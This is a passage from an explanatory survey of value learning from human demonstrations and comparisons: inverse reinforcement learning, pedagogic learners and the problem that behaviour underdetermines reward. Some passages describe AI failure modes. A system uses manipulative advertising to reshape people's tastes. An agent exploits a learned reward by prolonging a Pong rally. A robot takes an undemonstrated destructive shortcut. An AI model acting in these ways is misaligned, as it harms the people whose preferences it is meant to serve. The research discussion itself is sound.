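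In a further experiment, 80 demonstrators crossed a grid where certain tiles could launch them over dangerous ones, and observers judged whether the launching tiles were strong or weak. Demonstrators lost one point for each step and ten for landing on a dangerous tile. Those who were trying to teach still made more jumps, and more of their jumps were risky. Seeing their walks more than doubled observers' odds of judging correctly, but telling observers about the teaching made no difference. Observers were inferring how the tiles worked, not what anyone wanted, and with only two possible answers, interpreting the walks as teaching could help little.

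An observer's expectations can matter more in other settings. Ho and colleagues discuss a study by Butler and Markman in which an experimenter placed a block on some paperclips and they stuck to it. Four-year-olds explored the block's magnetism more if he had first told them to watch than if he had done the same thing deliberately without addressing them.

### When the best behaviour is a poor lesson

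A person sometimes has to give up reward to teach well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models teaching as a game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In one version, the person acts first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone.

In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples in a workshop. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

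Suppose θ is 0.49. Her best immediate output is two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to choose her best immediate output concludes that θ is below 0.5. It plans with the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 0.02 less. The robot then concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Its belief about θ is slightly wrong, but its output is worth 4.1 more to her than the 90 staples.

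The same sacrifice is worthwhile whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that acting as an expert is not always the best response to a learner that expects an expert. It can still be the best response in particular cases, such as the courtyard with w equal to 0, 1.5 or 4, where her best route is always at least as instructive as any other.

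They then compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated grid with several areas of high reward. The robot learned by maximum-entropy IRL, which matches feature counts. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive demonstrator chose the trajectory that maximised

R(τ; w) − η × (squared distance between the trajectory's feature counts and the expected counts under the true reward)

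where η sets how much teaching matters. In an illustrative case it visited both areas of high reward. Over 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the instructive demonstrations gave the robot lower regret and a more accurate reward. No people took part, and the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, so the experiment shows what good teaching could achieve with this algorithm. It doesn't show that people would teach this way.

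Regret was lowest when the robot assumed an intermediate β. At either extreme, the robot expects many different rewards to produce the same behaviour, so the teacher can't show it which of those rewards is hers.

### Literal and pedagogic learners

If people give demonstrations in order to teach, it seems natural to build a learner that expects this. Milli and Dragan call such a learner pedagogic, and they use "literal" for a learner that assumes the person is simply doing the task. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) argues for the pedagogic learner and compares it to a listener who considers why a speaker chose her words.

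Milli and Dragan illustrate the difference with a choice between grass and pavement. Suppose that people who mind walking on grass always take the pavement, and people who don't mind are equally likely to take either. When a literal learner sees someone on the pavement, it raises the probability that she minds grass from one half to two thirds, since half of the people who don't mind would also have walked there. A pedagogic learner becomes certain that she minds, because it assumes that someone who didn't mind would have walked on the grass to show it. That certainty is unfounded if she was only walking to work and wasn't trying to teach.

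In the courtyard example, suppose that a teacher has κ = 5 and that w is equally likely to be 0, 1.5 or 4. The table shows the average of −log₂ of the probability that each learner gives to the true w. A score of 0 means the learner is certain of the true value, and a learner that ignored the demonstration would score 1.58.

| Learner | She is doing the task | She is teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
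| Literal | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Pedagogic | 1.42 | 0.21 |

The pedagogic learner does best with a teacher, but with someone who is simply crossing the courtyard, it does little better than if it ignored her. After seeing route C, the literal learner gives w = 4 a probability of 0.73. The pedagogic learner gives it 0.94, because a teacher with w = 1.5 would hardly ever walk C. That is too confident if the person isn't teaching, since someone with w = 1.5 then walks C on 30% of days.

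Milli and Dragan prove that the two mistakes always rank this way. The literal learner's inference is the best possible one for a person who is simply doing the task, so a pedagogic learner can't do better with her. The proof also assumes that when a teacher adapts her demonstrations to a literal learner, that learner does at least as well as it would with a doer. A literal learner with a teacher must therefore do at least as well as a pedagogic learner with a doer. The choice of learner also depends on how often each mistake will happen, which the proof doesn't cover. With the numbers in the table, the pedagogic learner is the better choice if the person teaches more than about 65% of the time.

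The pedagogic learner did better than the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, but the evidence from people is less favourable. Milli and Dragan applied both learners to the walks from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. Even for the people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic learner identified the true reward slightly less often than the literal one, though the difference wasn't significant.

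One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The doing model was the better fit for 89.7% of the doing group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the showing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. However, the pedagogic learner was still more accurate in that simulation, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways.

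Assuming a mixture of doing and teaching didn't help the learner infer the reward from the real walks, although the mixture predicted them much better. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse for inferring the reward. In the courtyard, a model with the exact ratio of D walks to B walks would predict her behaviour better, but its estimate of w wouldn't improve if that ratio is the same for every w. The estimate could even be less accurate if the model was slightly worse at predicting the differences that do depend on w.

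Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal learner can leave a person unable to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot each add one block to a half-built shape. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person has to place her block at the side if she wants the first shape, but can use either position if she wants the second. A literal robot that sees her place a block at the side therefore only doubles its odds on the first shape. If it initially gave that shape a probability below one third, it still considers the second more likely and puts its own block on top, so no move of hers could have made it build the first shape.

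A pedagogic robot takes the side block as a signal for the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have placed her block on top just as easily. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the two players achieve the best possible result whenever each goal has its own signal and giving it takes no extra effort. They also argue that this makes the robot more responsive to the person, whether or not its model of her is accurate.

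But a robot can respond to a signal that she didn't mean to send. Their scoring gives 1 point for each correct block and subtracts 1 for each wrong one. Suppose the first shape has an initial probability of 0.2. The pedagogic robot then scores 2 points on average with a person who signals, and 1.2 with a person who picks at random between equally good positions. The literal robot scores 1.6 with either person. So Milli and Dragan's ranking holds here too, and the pedagogic robot is worth using only if she is likely to know the convention.

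### How to word the request

The designer can word the robot's request to encourage or discourage teaching. "Cross the courtyard as you normally would" asks the demonstrator only to do the task, while "show me what matters to you" encourages her to teach. On this evidence, the safest approach is to ask her to show and then interpret the demonstration literally, because a literal learner gains if she teaches and loses little if she ignores the request. The effect of the wording alone is uncertain, because Ho and colleagues also gave the groups they asked to show a financial reason to teach.

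A literal reading can still exaggerate how strongly a teacher prefers something. If w is 4, a doer takes C on 88% of days and a teacher with κ = 5 takes it on 99%. A learner that allows any value of w and treats many of the teacher's walks as ordinary behaviour will estimate w at about 6.9. The robot would still take C in this courtyard, but elsewhere it would walk six extra steps to spare one cell of grass, when the teacher would accept only four. If the strength of a preference matters, it is better to ask the teacher to act as she normally would.

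A request can also direct her attention without asking her to teach in general, as when Merker and colleagues' robot names a feature it is uncertain about. Its likelihood has a separate β for each feature:

P(τ | w) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ))

If she pays no attention to a feature, its β is close to zero and her demonstration gives no information about its weight. Suppose she walks A while thinking only about the time. The ordinary likelihood gives w = 0 a probability of 0.82, but with a β of zero for grass, the posterior stays at one third for each value of w. If the robot then tells her it is uncertain about grass and she walks A again, a probability of 0.82 for w = 0 is reasonable.

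The robot asks about features that vary widely between a person's demonstrations, and it weights the demonstrations given before and after it asks differently. In the user study, participants gave more informative demonstrations after hearing what the robot was unsure about than after watching its behaviour.

Training people to demonstrate can also have large effects. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) had 20 novices practise guiding a robot arm to pick up blocks. Half practised with a headset that displayed a target path, grasp and speed. Everyone then gave new demonstrations without the headset, and each person's demonstrations trained a separate policy. Policies from the headset group succeeded more often, by 63 percentage points on the block tasks and 55 on a longer task. Two months later, without further training, the headset group still led by 24 points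 on an obstacle task and 39 points with unfamiliar fruit.

These robots copied behaviour without inferring a reward, but training people in the same way could mislead a robot that does infer one. The headset trained people to keep their path, grasp and speed consistent, because inconsistent demonstrations had produced poor policies in simulation even when all of them completed the task. Merker and colleagues' method treats consistency as a sign that the person cares about a feature. A reward learner using this method could wrongly infer that a trained demonstrator has firm preferences about path and speed, when she is only following her training.

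## What demonstrations can show about human values

Suppose the learner makes none of these mistakes and correctly infers that w is 4. That value still doesn't explain why she avoids the grass. She may care about the lawn, she may want to keep her shoes dry, or the gardener may shout at people who walk on the grass. All three reasons produce the same walks, but the difference matters when the robot crosses instead. If she only wants to keep her shoes dry, the robot doesn't need to avoid the grass, because it has no shoes.

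Stuart Russell has proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain about them, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Bajgar and colleagues regard Bayesian IRL as one way to put these principles into practice. Demonstrations can play this role only if people's behaviour reflects their values and the learner has a usable model of how values lead to behaviour. The demonstrations also have to cover the situations where the machine's conduct will matter.

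### Impulses, pressures and unsettled tastes

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that observed choices mix values with impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and fads, and that a preference ordering built from those choices can't separate the values from the rest. A learner that watches someone smoke 20 cigarettes a day will infer that she likes smoking, even if she has tried to stop five times. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), AI researchers have largely assumed, without considering alternatives, that behaviour reveals values.

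The objection is more serious for records of everyday life than for demonstration queries. If a robot asks her to show it how to stock the kitchen, she can leave out the cigarettes. But she also knows she is being observed, so her demonstration may reflect less impulse and more social pressure.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tries to learn values explicitly. Someone first lists the values relevant to a task. The method then uses comparisons and demonstrations to learn how well each action serves each value and how much weight each person gives each value. A person can dispute a weight on a named value more easily than a number in an unlabelled reward. However, the two tests used simulated firefighters and drivers, and the method assumes that values are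 the main thing guiding behaviour, which is the point in dispute.

People may also not yet know what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. They assume that her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as she does by copying her latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of her preferences. If she gives up on comedies after two bad ones, the observer may never learn whether she would prefer them to documentaries.

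The result is better if her choices settle into a Boltzmann pattern around her true preferences, because the observer can then recover the full reward from how often she chooses each option. In both cases her tastes are fixed from the start and she gradually discovers them, so the model doesn't cover someone whose values change.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Now suppose that her behaviour does reflect settled values. The learner has to work backwards through whatever process turned those values into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process a planner. A planner p takes a reward R and returns a policy π:

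p(R) = π

The learner observes only the person's policy π and has to infer both the planner p, which turns a reward into a policy, and the reward R. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward, because the planner could ignore the reward and always return π. Whatever the robot does, its regret under some of those rewards is at least half the largest regret possible.

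If she walks B in the courtyard, all these pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the route with the highest reward | −length − 1.5 × grass | She dislikes detours and grass, and acts sensibly |
| Takes the route with the lowest reward | length + 1.5 × grass | She likes detours and grass, and always does the opposite of what she wants |
| Ignores the reward and returns her policy | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
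| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |

Demonstrations in other yards don't help distinguish the two pairs. If builders fence off B, the sensible pair predicts C because −8 is the highest remaining reward. The reversed pair also predicts C, because 8 is the lowest of 8.5, 8 and 11.5. The difference appears only when the robot acts. A competent robot maximising the reversed reward would take D, the worst route for her. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability, and either will do for prediction. A robot also needs the reward to choose its actions.

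When too many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Running any pair that fits will generate her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The planner that ignores the reward comes close to this minimum because it needs only the policy and a line or two of code. The reward of 1 for whatever she does also comes close.

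They argue that a sensible pair needs more information, because it must also specify how far each choice fell short of what she wanted. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those people would have to include how much of each price was due to this bias.

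They present this last step as a conjecture. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the right pair is a single character. But the problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. Changing "highest" to "lowest" and flipping the sign of the reward hardly affects the length of a program. In the courtyard, the reversed reward is even slightly shorter, because it has no minus signs. An engineer would write the same formula as a cost to minimise. Her behaviour doesn't show whether the number is a cost that she is sensibly minimising or a reward that she is perversely minimising.

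### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A learner needs some of these, which the paper calls normative assumptions.

The Boltzmann formula depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so β = −1 with the reversed reward gives every route the same probability as β = 1 with the true reward. Demonstrations alone therefore can't distinguish the two. A designer who requires β to be positive rules out the reversed reward by assuming that people tend to choose what they want. Few would dispute this assumption, but it doesn't determine which of people's choices are mistakes.

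In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn a demonstrator's planner from data. They simulated an optimal demonstrator and five biased ones, then added a version of each that also made random errors. Each demonstrator acted in grids of 196 cells, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. One learner trained on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used the planner it had learned to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Another, which had no known rewards, started with a planner trained on optimal behaviour, then adjusted the planner and its reward estimates together.

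The table shows how much reward a robot would earn by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Learner's model of the demonstrator | Without random errors | With random errors | All twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned with the reward, starting from optimal planning | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
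| Assumed optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assumed optimal, with exact planning | 96 | 48 | 72 |
| Learned with the reward, from scratch | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. The benefit was clearest for demonstrators who overvalued immediate rewards and also made random errors. For them, the learner with known rewards reached 99%, while the one that assumed Boltzmann errors reached about 76%. But Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed, because a neural network plans imprecisely. When demonstrators made no random errors, exact planning with the wrong assumption did better than a learned planner, even though most of those demonstrators were biased.

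The bottom row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. A learner can be the best at predicting people's behaviour and still fail to learn what they want. With an optimal demonstrator, the learner that started from scratch predicted 72% of moves in new grids, compared with 60 to 64% for the other networks, but the reward it learned was almost worthless. The paper reports the same score for all twelve demonstrators, which looks suspicious, though a variant that trained the planner and the reward in turn did no better, at −4%.

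It would be hard to repeat this with real people. Researchers would have to know what people wanted in thousands of tasks, and those people would have to plan the same way in the tasks that matter. Shah and colleagues call the second condition a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different tasks. Tasks with an agreed goal, such as reaching a square on a grid, also tend to be the ones where values are least in dispute.

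Looking inside the planner would provide a different kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. In this situation the two rewards are exact opposites. An observer who could see that she reasoned from the cards and ignored Bob's manner would know that she wanted the money.

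This works only if the observer knows which part of Alice's reasoning represents the cards, which is hard to establish in a brain. In practice, people would watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that conclusions drawn from this already rely on many normative assumptions.

### Whether comparisons escape the argument

An answer to a comparison query is also behaviour. If a person says she prefers C to A, the learner infers that C has the higher reward, but this inference assumes that people name the option they like more. Someone with the reversed reward who always named the option she liked less would give the same answers. Asking for an explanation doesn't avoid the problem, because the explanation is also behaviour.

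The assumption is easier to accept for comparisons, though, because less can go wrong in judging two finished walks than in finding a good route and steering the robot along it. If the learner treats her comparisons as accurate, it can use them to check its model of her demonstrations, much as Shah and colleagues' learner used tasks with known rewards. If she walks B but says that C would have been better, that is evidence of a mistake in her planning or steering. But comparisons can't correct a bias that affects them in the same way as her demonstrations.

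### What people cannot show

Even with a correct model of how a person plans, the learner has evidence only of what she does in situations she has faced. Bajgar and colleagues note that many of the risky situations in which an AI system most needs to be reliable may be rare in natural records. A simulator can stage some of them, such as a child running in front of a car, which nobody can ask a driver to demonstrate on a real road. But the driver knows that no child is in danger in the simulator, so she may act differently there.

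A smooth demonstration also leaves out what to do when something goes wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way for a robot to learn the job, because it doesn't find out where the spare coffee is kept or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

Restraint is harder still to demonstrate. Suppose the robot has a cutting arm and could cross in three steps by cutting through a hedge, without touching the grass. With w = 1.5, the learned reward for this route is −3, compared with −7.5 for B, so the robot takes it. She has never cut through the hedge, but she has never had a cutting arm, so her walks provide no evidence that she would mind. As a machine gains abilities that people lack, their own restraint provides less evidence about what it should leave alone.

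*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a related limit for agents that act optimally and that correctly predict the effects of their actions in the environment where they are observed. The paper is about AI systems, but the argument applies to anyone who acts on a model of how the world works.

In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The observer sees the results of both treatments and wants to know which one the system would choose if a second drug fixed patients' blood pressure at a particular level. The observer can't tell, even though 40% of the observed patients have that blood pressure naturally, because the system might believe that those patients differ from the rest in other ways. Two models of the disease fit all the data but lead to different choices. In general,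 an observer can rule out more choices when the new conditions were common in the old data, so emergencies, which are rare, are among the hardest cases to predict.

### Judging instead of doing

People can often recognise behaviour that they can't produce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A person watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better clip in each pair, while the robot practised using the reward learned so far. They used the same method to teach another simulated robot to run on one leg with 800 comparisons. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) applies this approach to flying.

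Whether anyone can demonstrate a backflip depends on what counts as a demonstration, though it is often treated as impossible. Controlling the robot's joints by hand through a backflip would be very hard, but a video can show what one looks like. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) taught the skill from one video and 350 human ratings. In the same test, Christiano and colleagues' method managed only one backflip with 350 comparisons, though they had used far more comparisons in their own experiments.

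A person can also judge behaviour in situations too dangerous to stage. She can compare two simulated responses to a child in the road without having to react in time herself. If the learner shows her the route through the hedge, she can reject it before the robot cuts anything.

But people can judge only what they can see and follow. When trained on human comparisons, Christiano and colleagues' agent never got past the first level of the video game Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In their robot tasks, the researchers removed the usual penalty for large forces at the joints because a person watching can't see those forces. A judge might therefore approve of a movement that strains the motors.

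Judgements also have a coverage problem. In one test with a simulated judge, the learner collected all its comparisons at the beginning of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Early clips don't show what an agent will do once it gets better at earning the learned reward, so Christiano and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons throughout training. Even then, the judge can object to cutting the hedge only if the learner shows it to her.

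### Whose reward it is

A robot that observes someone every morning could correctly infer that she wants coffee. If it adopted her reward function as its own, it would wrongly want coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this flaw obvious and easy to fix. The robot should have the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward and use what it learns about her only for that purpose, so that it brings her the coffee.

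This settles whose reward the robot should serve, but not how its own actions affect that reward. In the courtyard each step lowers the reward by 1, perhaps because walking tires her. If so, the robot's steps don't matter to her, and at w = 1.5 it should take C, which avoids the grass. A robot that applies the formula to its own walk would instead take B, damaging a cell of grass to save two steps she doesn't mind. But if she is waiting for a parcel that the robot is carrying, its steps matter and B may be right. The robot can't learn which case applies by watching her walk, because she is always the one walking, but it can ask which of two routes she would like it to take.

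The robot may also influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they like the products. The purchases could mean that people have new tastes and are acting sensibly on them, or that their tastes are unchanged and the system has disrupted their planning. If the system gives even a small probability to the new tastes being genuine, it may expect to gain by giving people tastes that are very easy to satisfy. Making the system serve people's reward instead of its own doesn't prevent this. The system also needs assumptions about which changes in behaviour count as changes in what people want.

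### What a demonstration can reveal unasked

People can demonstrate a behaviour without the machine proposing one first, which matters most when the machine can't yet produce anything worth comparing. Demonstrations can also reveal concerns that the designers didn't think to ask about. Rawat and Rust report that the Google Maps trips showed how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Someone designing comparisons would have had to think of scenery first, or happen to show routes that differed in it, whereas trip data includes drivers' choices of scenic roads even if nobody asks about scenery.

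Wiliński and colleagues argue that developers of language models underuse demonstrations. They repeated their experiment with a different model, Gemma 3, and 4,000 demonstrations. After fine-tuning alone, a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's 50.1% of the time, excluding ties. Further training on the extracted reward raised this to 61.8%. However, GPT-5.1 wrote these demonstrations too, so although the result shows that a reward can capture a style of answering, it doesn't show that the reward captures what people value. The reward also can't represent any concern that its eight features don't reflect.

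The courtyard learner has the same weakness and treats a single walk along D as an error. But if she walks D twice in a row, it should treat this as a sign that its model is missing something. With β = 1, the model gives two independent walks along D a probability below 1 in 10,000 for every value of w. The learner can't identify the missing feature from length and grass, but it can report the mismatch to the designer. The designer can then ask her why she goes that way, and she may say that D passes the bakery.
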